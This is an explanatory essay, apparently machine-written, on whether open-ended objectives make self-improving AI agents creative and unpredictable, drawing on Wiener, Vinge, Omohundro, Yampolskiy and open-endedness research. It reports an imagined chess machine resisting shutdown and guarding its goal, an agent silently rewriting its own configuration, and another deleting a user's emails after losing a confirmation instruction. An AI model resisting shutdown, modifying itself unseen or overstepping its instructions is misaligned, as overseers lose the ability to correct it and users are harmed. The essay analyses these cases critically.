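# Do open-ended objectives make self-improving AI agents creative and unpredictable?

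## The question and the argument behind it

In artificial intelligence, an objective is what people build, train or tell a system to bring about, and the standard by which they judge its results. Some objectives specify much more in advance than others. If a programmer tells a system to win a game of chess, the rules define a win exactly. If a programmer tells a system to make people happy, it could use company, medicine, money or a drug, and the programmer might welcome some of these and dread others. Another programmer might fill a simulated world with small programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and give them no instruction beyond "survive and copy yourself", so that continuing to exist is the only measure of success.

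People often expect the happiness system and the evolving population to act in novel and unpredictable ways, and they expect this even more of a system that can rewrite itself. This expectation is old and may be right, but it combines several separate claims, and people use the word "open-ended" for at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

The term "open-ended objective" covers three different things. A broad goal is one that very different outcomes could satisfy, such as "make people happy" or "produce art". An unbounded goal is one for which more is always better. Open-ended search is a process that keeps producing new things without a fixed target. Because the same term covers all three, it is easy to make an argument about one and draw a conclusion about another.

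Biological evolution is the model for open-ended search. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, contrast evolution with an ordinary machine-learning program, which stops once it has found a solution or failed to. Evolution has kept producing new forms of life for several billion years. Researchers who build artificial worlds of evolving programs, such as Thomas Ray's Tierra, usually have no particular problem to solve and hope to watch complexity grow. The requirement to survive and reproduce works more like a filter than a goal, because a bacterium and a whale both pass it, and what it takes to pass changes whenever the organisms around them change.

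The usual example of an unbounded goal is "make as many paperclips as possible". This goal is narrow, since every way of achieving it produces paperclips. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an earlier example of the same kind in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. "Cheer up my grandmother this afternoon" is instead a broad goal, since a visit, a song or a phone call might achieve it, but it is bounded because it ends with the afternoon.

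A small change of wording can move an objective from one class to another. A single victory satisfies the objective "win this game". In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) imagined a chess program that values the total number of games it wins, so it always has another game to win.

| Objective | Very different outcomes satisfy it | More is always better | Search without a fixed target |
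|---|---|---|---|
| Win this game of chess | No | No | No |
| Win as many games of chess as possible | No | Yes | No |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | No | Yes | No |
| Cheer up one person this afternoon | Yes | No | No |
| Make people as happy as possible | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Survive and copy yourself", in an evolving population | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer keeps finding what it produces both new and learnable. Under this definition, a system with a fixed goal can be open-ended for as long as its strategies keep developing. The paper's examples include a system that reached superhuman level at the board game Go, although the goal in Go is as narrow as the goal in chess.

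### Agents, proxies and self-modification

An agent is a system that has goals and acts to make them more likely. The textbook model, which Omohundro sets out in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), gives the agent two separate parts. A utility function *U* assigns a number to each possible future, a higher number for a better one. A probability distribution *P* holds the agent's beliefs about what its actions would lead to. For each available action *a*, the agent works out the expected utility,

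EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *U*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible futures *s*, and then it takes the action with the highest total. It observes what happens, updates *P* and chooses again.

An optimiser is any process that searches for the options that score highest on an objective. A textbook agent is an optimiser. So is a program that breeds simulated robots and keeps the fastest walkers, even though none of the robots has walking speed as a goal.

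The formula needs a number for every future, but nobody can measure happiness directly. Designers therefore use a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as smiles for happiness. Wiener described the danger of such stand-ins with a military example. The builders of a machine for nuclear war would have to train it on a war game, because they couldn't train it on real nuclear wars. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He asked designers to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

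Self-modification is an agent's changing of its own code, prompts (the written instructions it works from), memory, tools or weights (the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns). Self-improvement is self-modification that raises the agent's performance by some measure. An agent can modify itself without improving. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relay a report about OpenClaw, a language-model agent that carries out tasks for its user. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the drift for two weeks. Nothing in the report indicates that these changes improved the agent. In 2007, Omohundro described a far stricter standard, under which a system would have formal models of its own program and hardware, and could reason about possible changes and alter every part of itself. He told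 his audience that no such system existed. Present agents that edit their own prompts and code meet a looser standard.

### The argument in three premises

With these terms the common expectation becomes an argument.

1. Many different outcomes can satisfy a broad goal.
2. A capable optimiser finds ways of reaching its goal that its designers did not think of.
3. An agent that modifies itself changes how it searches, so forecasts about the earlier version lapse.

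Therefore a capable, self-modifying agent with a broad goal will behave creatively and unpredictably.

The opening premise is nearly true by definition, so it supports less than it seems to. It describes the outcomes available to the agent, but the conclusion is about which ones the agent picks, and an agent with a thousand acceptable options could take the same one every time.

The argument rests mostly on the premise about capable optimisers. This premise is an empirical claim that does not depend on how broad the objective is, so if it holds, it should hold for a narrow objective like chess as well as a broad one like happiness.

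According to the argument, self-modification makes an agent harder to predict because a forecaster's evidence is about how one version searches, and the next version may consider options the old one never generated. Some modifications don't have this effect. Omohundro describes programs that run faster by storing answers in a table instead of recomputing them. A sorting program that improves itself this way still returns the same sorted lists. Earlier forecasts become unreliable only when a modification changes which options the agent considers, what it believes about them, how it scores them, or how many it can evaluate before it must act.

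### Early statements and their descendants

Wiener's article, which grew out of a December 1959 lecture, disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest version scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained, command of the board and mobility, then played the move with the highest score. A learning version also stopped occasionally to review past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that were sometimes quite unforeseen, though they remained clumsy in the endgame.

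By the definitions above, the checkers program modified itself, but it changed only its weights. The list of factors and the objective stayed as the programmer had written them. Wiener worried mostly about speed. He allowed that people might in principle understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but that could be long after the machine had finished its task, too late for criticism to help.

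In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the arrival of superhuman machine intelligence a point "where our models must be discarded". He built on an argument from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build better ones. Vinge said that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reprints his account of sending the editor John Campbell roughly this kind of story, about a superhuman intelligence. Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. To know exactly what a much cleverer character would do, an author would have to be that clever. The author can still be confident that the character will succeed, and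 later writers named this combination of unpredictable actions and a predictable outcome Vingean uncertainty. The difficulty comes from intelligence alone, so a novelist would have the same trouble writing a superhuman chess player as a superhuman poet.

Omohundro's Singularity Summit talk is the early source closest to the whole argument. He began with the thought that a self-improving system would seem "extremely unpredictable", because someone who understands today's version might not understand tomorrow's, but he spent most of the talk arguing against this unpredictability. He also described a "creativity drive", in which almost any goal gives an agent reason to look for new ways of achieving it, and an open-ended goal gives it more reason. He suggested that music, love and poetry could arise this way. He derived the drive from the theory of rational choice, without experiments, and did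 not say which sense of "open-ended" he meant.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof of a much stronger version. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. At most, the proof rules out predicting every exact decision, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance. The proof also applies to any goal, so it gives no reason to think that broad goals make a system less predictable.

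Sheth and colleagues conclude that open-ended AI is intrinsically unpredictable. They argue that a fixed reward gives an observer a basis for prediction, since a trained system is more likely to do what scores well, and that open-ended systems lack this basis. But the definition they adopt already requires that a system's later products become harder to foresee for an observer who has stopped learning, so any system that meets it is unpredictable in that sense. A definition can't settle whether an agent with the instruction "make people happy" would meet it.

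### Where the argument could fail

Systems with narrow goals also surprise people, and the checkers program had a very narrow one. Yampolskiy points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, did not know what move their systems would make on each turn and could predict only that the systems would try to win. Omohundro imagined a chess machine that resists being switched off, because a machine that is off wins no games, and that eventually starts building a spaceship to reach the resources in space. The goal in his story does not have to be broad to lead to this behavior, only unbounded.

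A broad goal might still change what people fail to predict. Deep Blue could surprise people only with its moves on the board, and everyone knew what the end of the game would look like. An instruction such as "make the world better", Yampolskiy's example of a goal that people know only in abstract terms, leaves open both the outcome and how to reach it. Testing whether breadth adds to the surprise would require comparing broad and narrow goals in agents of equal ability.

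A second doubt is that broad goals may produce sameness. The textbook agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, so if one trick produces the most smiles for the least effort, it has no reason to try another. The sameness here comes from the proxy, because the designer had a broad goal in mind but gave the agent a narrow one. Removing the target doesn't guarantee variety either. Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2017 that even the evolutionary algorithms built for creative divergence "run out of steam pretty fast" once they exhaust what is new in their search space.

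Finally, self-modification may leave the goal intact. This was Omohundro's main reply to the idea that self-improving systems would develop in wild directions. An agent that lets its utility function change will spend the future on things that its present function rates poorly, so it has strong reason to protect that function, for instance by keeping copies in safe places. He also argued that self-improvement would remove inconsistencies. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and waste fuel, so if it can inspect itself, it has reason to fix those preferences. On this account, self-modification makes agents more alike and easier to predict. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly replied to Vinge that anyone who knows what values the first superintelligences will have can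 make a fair guess at what the world will look like.

The reply assumes that the agent has a definite utility function, stored apart from its beliefs, and enough foresight to predict how a given edit would affect that function. Omohundro (2008) allowed for exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions. The OpenClaw agent that added to its own instructions each night differs greatly from his model, because it followed a text file that it could edit. Even if an agent's goal survives every rewrite, a later version may achieve it by means that no earlier version would have found.

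## What "open-ended" and "creative" mean

Whether an agent's latest method counts as new depends on who is observing and what they already know. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind include the observer in their formal definition of open-endedness. *ROTATE* (2025) applies this definition to a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners, and Sheth and colleagues base their argument for unpredictability on it.

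### Novelty and learnability

A system produces a numbered sequence of outputs, such as pictures, scientific papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer is the person or model whose predictions decide whether an output counts as novel. After seeing the first *t* outputs, the observer predicts a later output, number *T*. A loss function ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is. Because chance may affect what the system does, the definition uses the average loss, E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

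The system shows novelty if

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

If the observer's model stops updating at any moment, then for every output after that moment there is a later one that is harder for the model to predict.

The system is learnable if

for every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A system is open-ended for a given observer if it is both novel and learnable. It is learnable if watching it for longer before predicting a given output always lowers the observer's error.

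Suppose the loss is ln(1 + *T* − *t*), so that it depends only on how far ahead the observer is looking.

| Outputs seen so far | Output to predict | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | ln 11 ≈ 2.40 |
| 10 | 40 | ln 31 ≈ 3.43 |
| 30 | 40 | ln 11 ≈ 2.40 |

An observer who stops watching at output 10 finds output 40 harder to predict than output 20, and output 400 harder still, so the system is novel. If the observer watches until output 30, the prediction loss for output 40 drops back down to 2.40, so the system is also learnable. But the loss for the next output is always ln 2, about 0.69, however many outputs the observer has seen. The system therefore stays open-ended forever, while its next few outputs remain as predictable as they were at the start.

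Other open-ended systems are harder to forecast. A loss of *T* − *t*/2 also meets both conditions. Watching until output 30 instead of output 10 cuts the loss for output 40 from 35 to 25, but the loss for the next output rises from 6 after ten outputs to 16 after thirty, because the system changes faster than the observer learns. A loss of 1 − 1/(1 + *T* − *t*) meets both conditions too, yet never reaches 1 however far ahead the observer looks. The definition determines the direction in which errors move, but not how large they are or how fast they grow. A forecaster who knows only that a system is open-ended therefore can't tell whether next week will be hard to predict.

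### Televisions, aircraft and a month of training

A television showing random static is unpredictable in the everyday sense, since nobody can guess every dot in the next frame, but it isn't open-ended under the definition. Once an observer has learned that every dot is random, the millionth frame from now is no harder to predict than the next one, so there is no novelty. A television that switches at intervals to a new pattern chosen at random isn't open-ended either. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier patterns carry no information about the next one, so watching for longer doesn't make it easier to predict, and the learnability requirement isn't met.

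Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as well as the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a mouse, an aerospace engineering student and a superintelligent alien observing a system that designs aircraft. The mouse may find every design new but can't learn the principles behind them. The student is surprised by the designs and learns from them. The alien understands them all and finds nothing new. The system is therefore open-ended only for the student.

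An observer can also lose the ability to learn while the system continues as before. In another of the paper's examples, a person reads Wikipedia articles in order of increasing difficulty until their memory is full. They then forget what a derivative is, so they find the article on the chain rule harder, and having read more articles no longer helps.

The loss function also reflects what the observer cares about. A research student following another laboratory's papers will study the methods and ignore the font. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose the loss without knowledge of the system, since otherwise an observer could ignore the real outputs and judge an invented sequence to be open-ended instead. But *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies communities of language-model agents, objects that most definitions make researchers choose the dimensions of analysis beforehand, while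 open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody fully anticipated. An observer who tracked only fonts would miss a major change in methods and might wrongly conclude that the laboratory had run out of ideas.

The observer can also be an AI model. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a model trained on images and text in place of a person. A program searches for simulated worlds that keep producing images the model represents differently from even the most similar earlier image. This score measures novelty relative to earlier images and has no separate test for learnability, so it depends heavily on which images the model represents as similar. The model would probably represent two frames of static as similar. If so, static would score badly because of the model's representations, not because of the formula.

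Hughes and colleagues also apply the definition to AdA, a 2023 agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The world offered 25 billion task variants, and training favoured those the agent could learn most from. Here the outputs are successive saved versions of the agent, and a human observer tries to predict what each will be able to do. Later versions could handle a wider range of tasks they had not trained on. The order of the tasks also made the progression understandable, so the observer could learn from it.

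AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited richness of its tasks and size of its neural network. They call AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month, and reserve "infinitely open-ended" for systems that remain open-ended over any horizon. No finite experiment could confirm infinite open-endedness, so in practice a claim of open-endedness needs to specify a time period.

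In 2024 they judged that the language models of the time were not open-ended for any observer who could model the training data. As with TV static, a fixed body of data stops offering anything new once an observer has learned its patterns. They allowed that retraining on new data, or adding new material to the text a model works from, could change this. An agent that acts, reads the results and keeps notes for later receives such material all the time, so it could be open-ended even if the model it is built around is not.

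### Improvement and reproduction

The definition doesn't require the outputs to get better. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that an agent could produce new and learnable strategies indefinitely without gaining any information that improves its performance. They propose measuring how much an agent has to know to do well.

Their setting is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives a reward and so learns about the unknown facts, θ, that determine which actions pay. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that is enough to choose an action *A* with that expected reward:

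*B*(ρ) = inf I(θ; *A*), over all ways of choosing *A* whose expected reward is at least ρ.

I(θ; *A*) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the choice of action reflects the facts. "Inf" means the smallest value. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

A fixed, finite set of actions can't pass this test. Picking one action out of a thousand takes at most about ten bits of information, and learning more than that doesn't improve the choice. An infinite set also fails if the actions' rewards are independent draws from one distribution, because the average bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

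Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment, the "insatiable linear bandit", amounts to an infinite row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn from a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about one in six is worth turning on. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. There are always more good switches to find, but the agent has to learn which ones they are. An agent that only considers the first hundred switches eventually has nothing useful left to learn. If it considers the whole row at once and acts on random guesses consistent with its beliefs, it turns on vast numbers of bad switches and its expected reward falls without limit. An agent that gradually considers more switches, on a suitable schedule, keeps improving.

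This result shows that two of the meanings of "open-ended objective" differ. An unbounded reward is not enough to make an environment open-ended. For example, a paperclip maker that finds one good factory design and copies it forever would collect more and more reward while learning nothing further. An unbounded reward is also unnecessary, since a variant of the switch problem with rewards of only 0 or 1 is still open-ended. The proofs cover only bandit problems, where an action doesn't change the situation the agent faces next, and Zhu and Van Roy leave changing environments to future work.

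An older approach starts from the causes of open-endedness. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions For Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four conditions that an evolving world must meet to be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues match each condition to a part of their own definition.

| Condition for open-ended evolution | Nearest counterpart in the observer's definition |
|---|---|
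| An individual must meet a minimal criterion before it can reproduce | Learnability |
| New individuals create new ways of meeting that criterion | Novelty |
| Individuals decide for themselves how to interact with the world | The observer cannot intervene in the system |
| The encoding of individuals sets no limit on how complex they can become | Novelty |

The minimal criterion is the least an organism must do for its line to continue, which on Earth is to survive and reproduce. *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes a different one in Chromaria, an artificial world in which a creature must plant itself somewhere with colours similar to its own. In a controlled experiment, Soros and Stanley found that Chromaria stagnated when one of the four conditions was not met. This supports the claim that the condition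 is necessary, at least in that world, but doesn't show that the four together are sufficient.

The matches in the table are loose. A minimal criterion is a threshold for breeding and involves no observer, whereas learnability concerns only an observer's errors. Hughes and colleagues don't require evolution, so they can also count programs that train by playing against themselves as open-ended. An agent told to "make people as happy as possible" has no offspring and no threshold at which it has done enough, so Soros and Stanley's conditions hardly apply to it, but the observer-based definition can.

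### Creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. The standard definition in creativity research requires only novelty and value, according to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024). Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the individual from ideas that are new in history. A child who works out a proof that Euclid already knew is creative only in the first sense.

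Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a cook puts together two ingredients that nobody serves together.
- Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities inside an existing style or set of rules, which she called a conceptual space. A new sonnet in the traditional form is an example.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have thoughts that were previously inconceivable. The invention of non-Euclidean geometry is a common example.

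An observer who knows the rules of a style has some basis for predicting the first two kinds of result, but not the results of transformational creativity. Boden thought that only transformational creativity produces the most radical surprise.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two ways to judge whether an agent is creative. The functionalist way is to judge whether its product is new, surprising and valuable. The ontological way is to examine the process and whoever carries it out, including motives, intentions, learning from experience and the influence of other people's work. They find that language-model agents meet the functionalist standard in the combinational and exploratory senses of creativity. They find that the agents fall short of the ontological standard because the agents work on problems that others give them, their underlying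 model doesn't change with experience, and they don't act intentionally.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also deny that these agents reach transformational creativity. They argue that a language model stays within what people have already written because it chooses its next action by predicting likely text. For example, GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simplified expressions, which they class as extending known ideas rather than breaking with them. Their argument doesn't justify such a confident conclusion. Likely text in a new situation can be text that nobody has written before, and they allow that further training could push a model beyond the human patterns it learned. They also concede that testing for transformational creativity is an open problem, perhaps an unsolvable one, which makes it hard to know that an agent lacks it.

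Unlike Boden, Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that the output alone is enough to identify which kind of creativity produced it. Boden, as Soros and colleagues report, meant her three kinds to distinguish processes, and allowed that several kinds could contribute to one result. Her caution seems right for AI. If a program prints an unfamiliar system of geometry, we can't tell from the printout whether it changed the rules or recombined pieces of an obscure paper in its training data.

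The functionalist standard is more useful for predicting an agent's behaviour, because a plan can be just as unforeseen when the agent had no interest in making it. Franceschelli and Musolesi add that a product and the steps that led to it can differ in creativity. Routine steps can produce a surprising result, and an ingenious step can lead to an ordinary one, as when a cook invents a new way to chop vegetables but makes the usual stew.

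Creativity and open-endedness both involve novelty, but either can occur without the other. A poet who writes one great poem and stops is creative, but a sequence with one member can't be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics might keep producing obscure theorems that are new and learnable but have no value to anyone. The artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor argued in 2002 that an evolving system can be open-ended without being creative, since most artificial worlds produced only more of the same. To conclude that an open-ended system will be creative, we also need a reason to expect its outputs to be valuable.

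### From the definition to unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable. They adopt the novelty condition and assume that a lower loss means the observer gave the output a higher probability. They conclude that at any time *t*, the observer considers some future outputs less probable than nearer ones. Their example is a system that produces scientific discoveries, a few of which might help someone make a dangerous biological agent. An observer at time *t* can't foresee which discoveries will come later or assess whether they will be safe.

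Much of this follows from the definition if the observer's model stays frozen at time *t*. A safety test before release roughly meets that condition, because the testers' knowledge stops on the day of the test while the system keeps producing output. If a system really is open-ended, Sheth and colleagues have good reason to distrust a single certificate.

The novelty condition concerns average loss, which can rise even when the observer assigns a higher probability, on average, to the outputs that occur. Suppose the observer gives output 20 a probability of 0.5. With the usual logarithmic loss, −ln *P*, the loss is 0.69. For output 40, suppose the observer gives 0.9 to a result that occurs nine times in ten, and 0.0001 to the result that occurs otherwise. The average loss rises to 1.02, but the average probability also rises, to 0.81. Later outputs can thus count as more novel while being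 easier to guess most of the time and extremely surprising on rare occasions. This may be worse for safety than steady uncertainty, but it is a different problem and requires attention to rare events.

A system could design increasingly strange wallpaper forever without endangering anyone, so open-endedness alone does not imply harm. Sheth and colleagues make a similar point about alignment, noting that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that outputs people judge to be aligned with human values today may later give way to misaligned ones.

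The learnability condition weakens this conclusion. By definition, an observer who keeps watching an open-ended system predicts any given future output better than one who stopped earlier. With the logarithmic loss, if the observer checks in after every ten outputs, the loss never exceeds 2.40 between checks. With the loss of *T* − *t*/2, the same schedule leads to larger and larger losses. Both systems are open-ended, so the word "intrinsically" is justified only for a forecast that nobody updates. Whether an updated forecast stays accurate depends on how fast the system changes and how fast the observer learns.

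The argument also doesn't apply to an agent with a broad but fixed goal. Under Sheth and colleagues' own contrast, an agent built to make people happy has a fixed reward. The definition depends only on the sequence of outputs, so an agent with a fixed goal can be open-ended, as the Go program AlphaGo is, but it isn't necessarily so.

In one incident that Sheth and colleagues cite, an OpenClaw agent was working in a user's email inbox under an instruction to confirm before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software that condensed its earlier context discarded that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. The user could not stop it remotely. The agent's behavior was unexpected, but it resulted from losing an instruction during an ordinary task, not from an endless supply of novel outputs.

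Three agents with the same instruction, "make people happy", could behave differently. The first sends everybody the same cheerful message each morning, so anyone who watches it for a week can predict what it will do next. The second picks its actions at random, so its past actions don't help predict its future ones. The third keeps inventing new kinds of help, each building on what it learned from the one before. Only the third could be open-ended, and the instruction doesn't determine which of the three a designer will get.

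## Kinds of unpredictability

A forecaster can try to predict an agent's acts, its means, or its end result. Acts are the individual things the agent does, such as making a chess move or sending an email. Means are the kinds of resource and method it relies on, such as money or computing power. The end result is the state of the world it brings about. A forecaster can fail at predicting one of these and succeed at another, so it matters which one people have in mind when they call an agent unpredictable.

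In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is sure they will reach the airport. He would be just as sure if the friend lived in another part of the city and made completely different turns. He is confident because he believes the friend wants him to catch his flight, knows the city and can plan a route. He could also predict some of the means, since any route will use roads and fuel.

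### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Entropy puts numbers on the difference between predicting acts and predicting results. If a forecaster gives each possible outcome *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, the forecaster's uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Chess gives a numerical example of Vingean uncertainty. Suppose an amateur is playing against Deep Blue, which has 20 legal moves. The amateur has no idea which one it will choose and therefore gives each a probability of 5%. The uncertainty about the move is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The amateur also gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning (ignoring draws), so the uncertainty about the winner is only about 0.08 bits.

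Suppose the amateur plays RandomBlue instead of Deep Blue. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that draws each move at random from the amateur's forecast of what Deep Blue would do. The amateur has the same beliefs about the next move as before but now expects to win easily.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next move | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Chance that it beats the amateur | 99% | 1% |
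| Uncertainty about the winner | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| What an odd-looking move suggests | The move is better than the amateur realised | The draw produced a bad move |

An amateur can assign the same probabilities to Deep Blue's moves as to RandomBlue's and still expect different winners, because the probabilities leave out why each player chooses a move. Deep Blue picks the move it calculates to be best, while RandomBlue draws its move without regard to quality. An amateur with unlimited computing power could trace every line of play and so know both Deep Blue's move and the winner. Real players can't do this, so they have to reason from what they know about their opponent's aim and skill.

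Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the general rule that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If an amateur chess player could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, they could play just as well by copying those moves. The rule doesn't cover noughts and crosses, because an ordinary person can learn to play it perfectly. A reader's comment on the article adds that someone could find Deep Blue's next move by working through its calculations on paper. That would take far longer than any game, so the rule applies to forecasters with limited time and no machine to help them. It also applies to people designing a successor to an existing system, who have to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

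A famous example comes from Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts rarely play so early, and some professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. One of AlphaGo's own networks, trained on human games, gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

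An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 carries about 13.3 bits of surprise, but that probability came from a forecast of human play, and AlphaGo was not trying to play like a human. The commentators who suspected a mistake interpreted the move as they would have interpreted one of RandomBlue's. Anyone who already trusted AlphaGo's strength had reason to take the move as evidence that people had missed something in the position, and nobody had to revise their view of what AlphaGo was trying to do.

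### What a broad goal adds

As a chess program gets stronger, the result gets easier to predict, because everybody knows what counts as a win. A broad goal removes this advantage. Suppose an agent's instruction is "make people happy", and a forecaster thinks the agent is equally likely to interpret "happy" in any of four ways. Even if the agent never fails, the forecaster has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the result until learning which interpretation the agent follows.

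The next table compares this agent with one whose aim the forecaster knows. Failure counts as a single extra outcome. If the agent succeeds with probability *c*, the uncertainty with four readings is the uncertainty about success plus 2*c* bits.

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Uncertainty with one known aim | Uncertainty with four readings |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 2.17 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 2.27 bits |
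| 99% | 0.08 bits | 2.06 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 2.00 bits |

Greater competence removes the uncertainty in the middle column but barely changes it in the last column. An objective that can mean many things therefore makes a capable agent's result harder to predict, whereas skill at chess does not.

These 2 bits have nothing to do with intelligence, though. A box with four buttons, one of which somebody has pressed out of sight, produces the same uncertainty. The forecaster can often remove it easily by asking the designer, reading the agent's instructions or watching what it does for a day, and doesn't need to be as clever as the agent to do so. If a designer has built the agent to maximise a proxy such as smiles, the designer already knows which reading of the objective it follows. As in chess, the designer then can't predict the agent's acts but can predict their result, which is many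 smiles.

How uncertain a result seems also depends on how finely the forecaster describes it. Yudkowsky notes that "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final chess positions. Hardly anyone minds which one occurs. "Many smiles" also covers a vast number of outcomes, but people care a lot whether the smiles come from good company or from a drug. A confident, correct forecast that a goal will be met can still leave out what people most want to know.

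Bostrom's reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, has the same structure as the example of the four readings. Bostrom suggested listing the values that the creators of the first superintelligences might plausibly hold. Each value corresponds to an "attractor", the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible, and the world will probably settle into one of these states. If the list has eight equally likely values, the forecaster has 3 bits of uncertainty about the future of civilisation. The uncertainty is this small only because Bostrom assumes that the creators hold definite values and pass them on successfully to their machines.

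### Testing the proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy's proof is about acts and uses the same reasoning as Vinge's Principle. A person who could predict a superintelligence's decisions could copy them and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

This argument works only if the person can predict every decision. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one move is legal, without being as good at chess. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", so a person who correctly predicted 99 decisions in 100 would not contradict the proof. He adds that statistical prediction can only be so accurate, but the proof doesn't quantify that limit.

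Making the same decisions also doesn't show equal intelligence when the task is simple. A careful clerk would sort letters by postcode the same way a superintelligence would, and could predict its every decision without being as intelligent. Vinge's Principle excludes such cases by requiring that the domain be complicated. The proof has no such condition, although Yampolskiy remarks that unpredictability is particularly marked in novel domains.

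The proof has another problem if people can use tools. Someone with a copy of the program, the same inputs and a faster computer can learn each decision before the original system reaches it and then announce it, but only by relaying the copy's output. Either the proof covers only people without machines, or it counts a person plus a running copy as one smart predictor, in which case there is no contradiction.

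Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. But he also cites Arbital's observation that a system less capable than people may still surprise them by searching among options that people handle badly, so the gap can't be the only factor. Knowledge of the domain also matters. Chemists know enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology has many unmapped pathways, and newly discovered ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. An agent that tries to make people happy has to work with human psychology, which is a better reason to expect surprising acts than the breadth of the word "happy".

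Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. His proof doesn't establish this, because people can know some things about an agent without knowing its exact actions. For example, if a working filter checks every move a chess program proposes and blocks the illegal ones, the designers can be sure before a game starts that the program will never make an illegal move, even though they can't predict which moves it will make.

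### What undecidability rules out

Results from the theory of computation seem to support a stronger claim, since they limit even a forecaster with unlimited intelligence. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, under which no method can decide for every program whether it will show a given behaviour, such as producing a particular output, if some programs show that behaviour and others don't.

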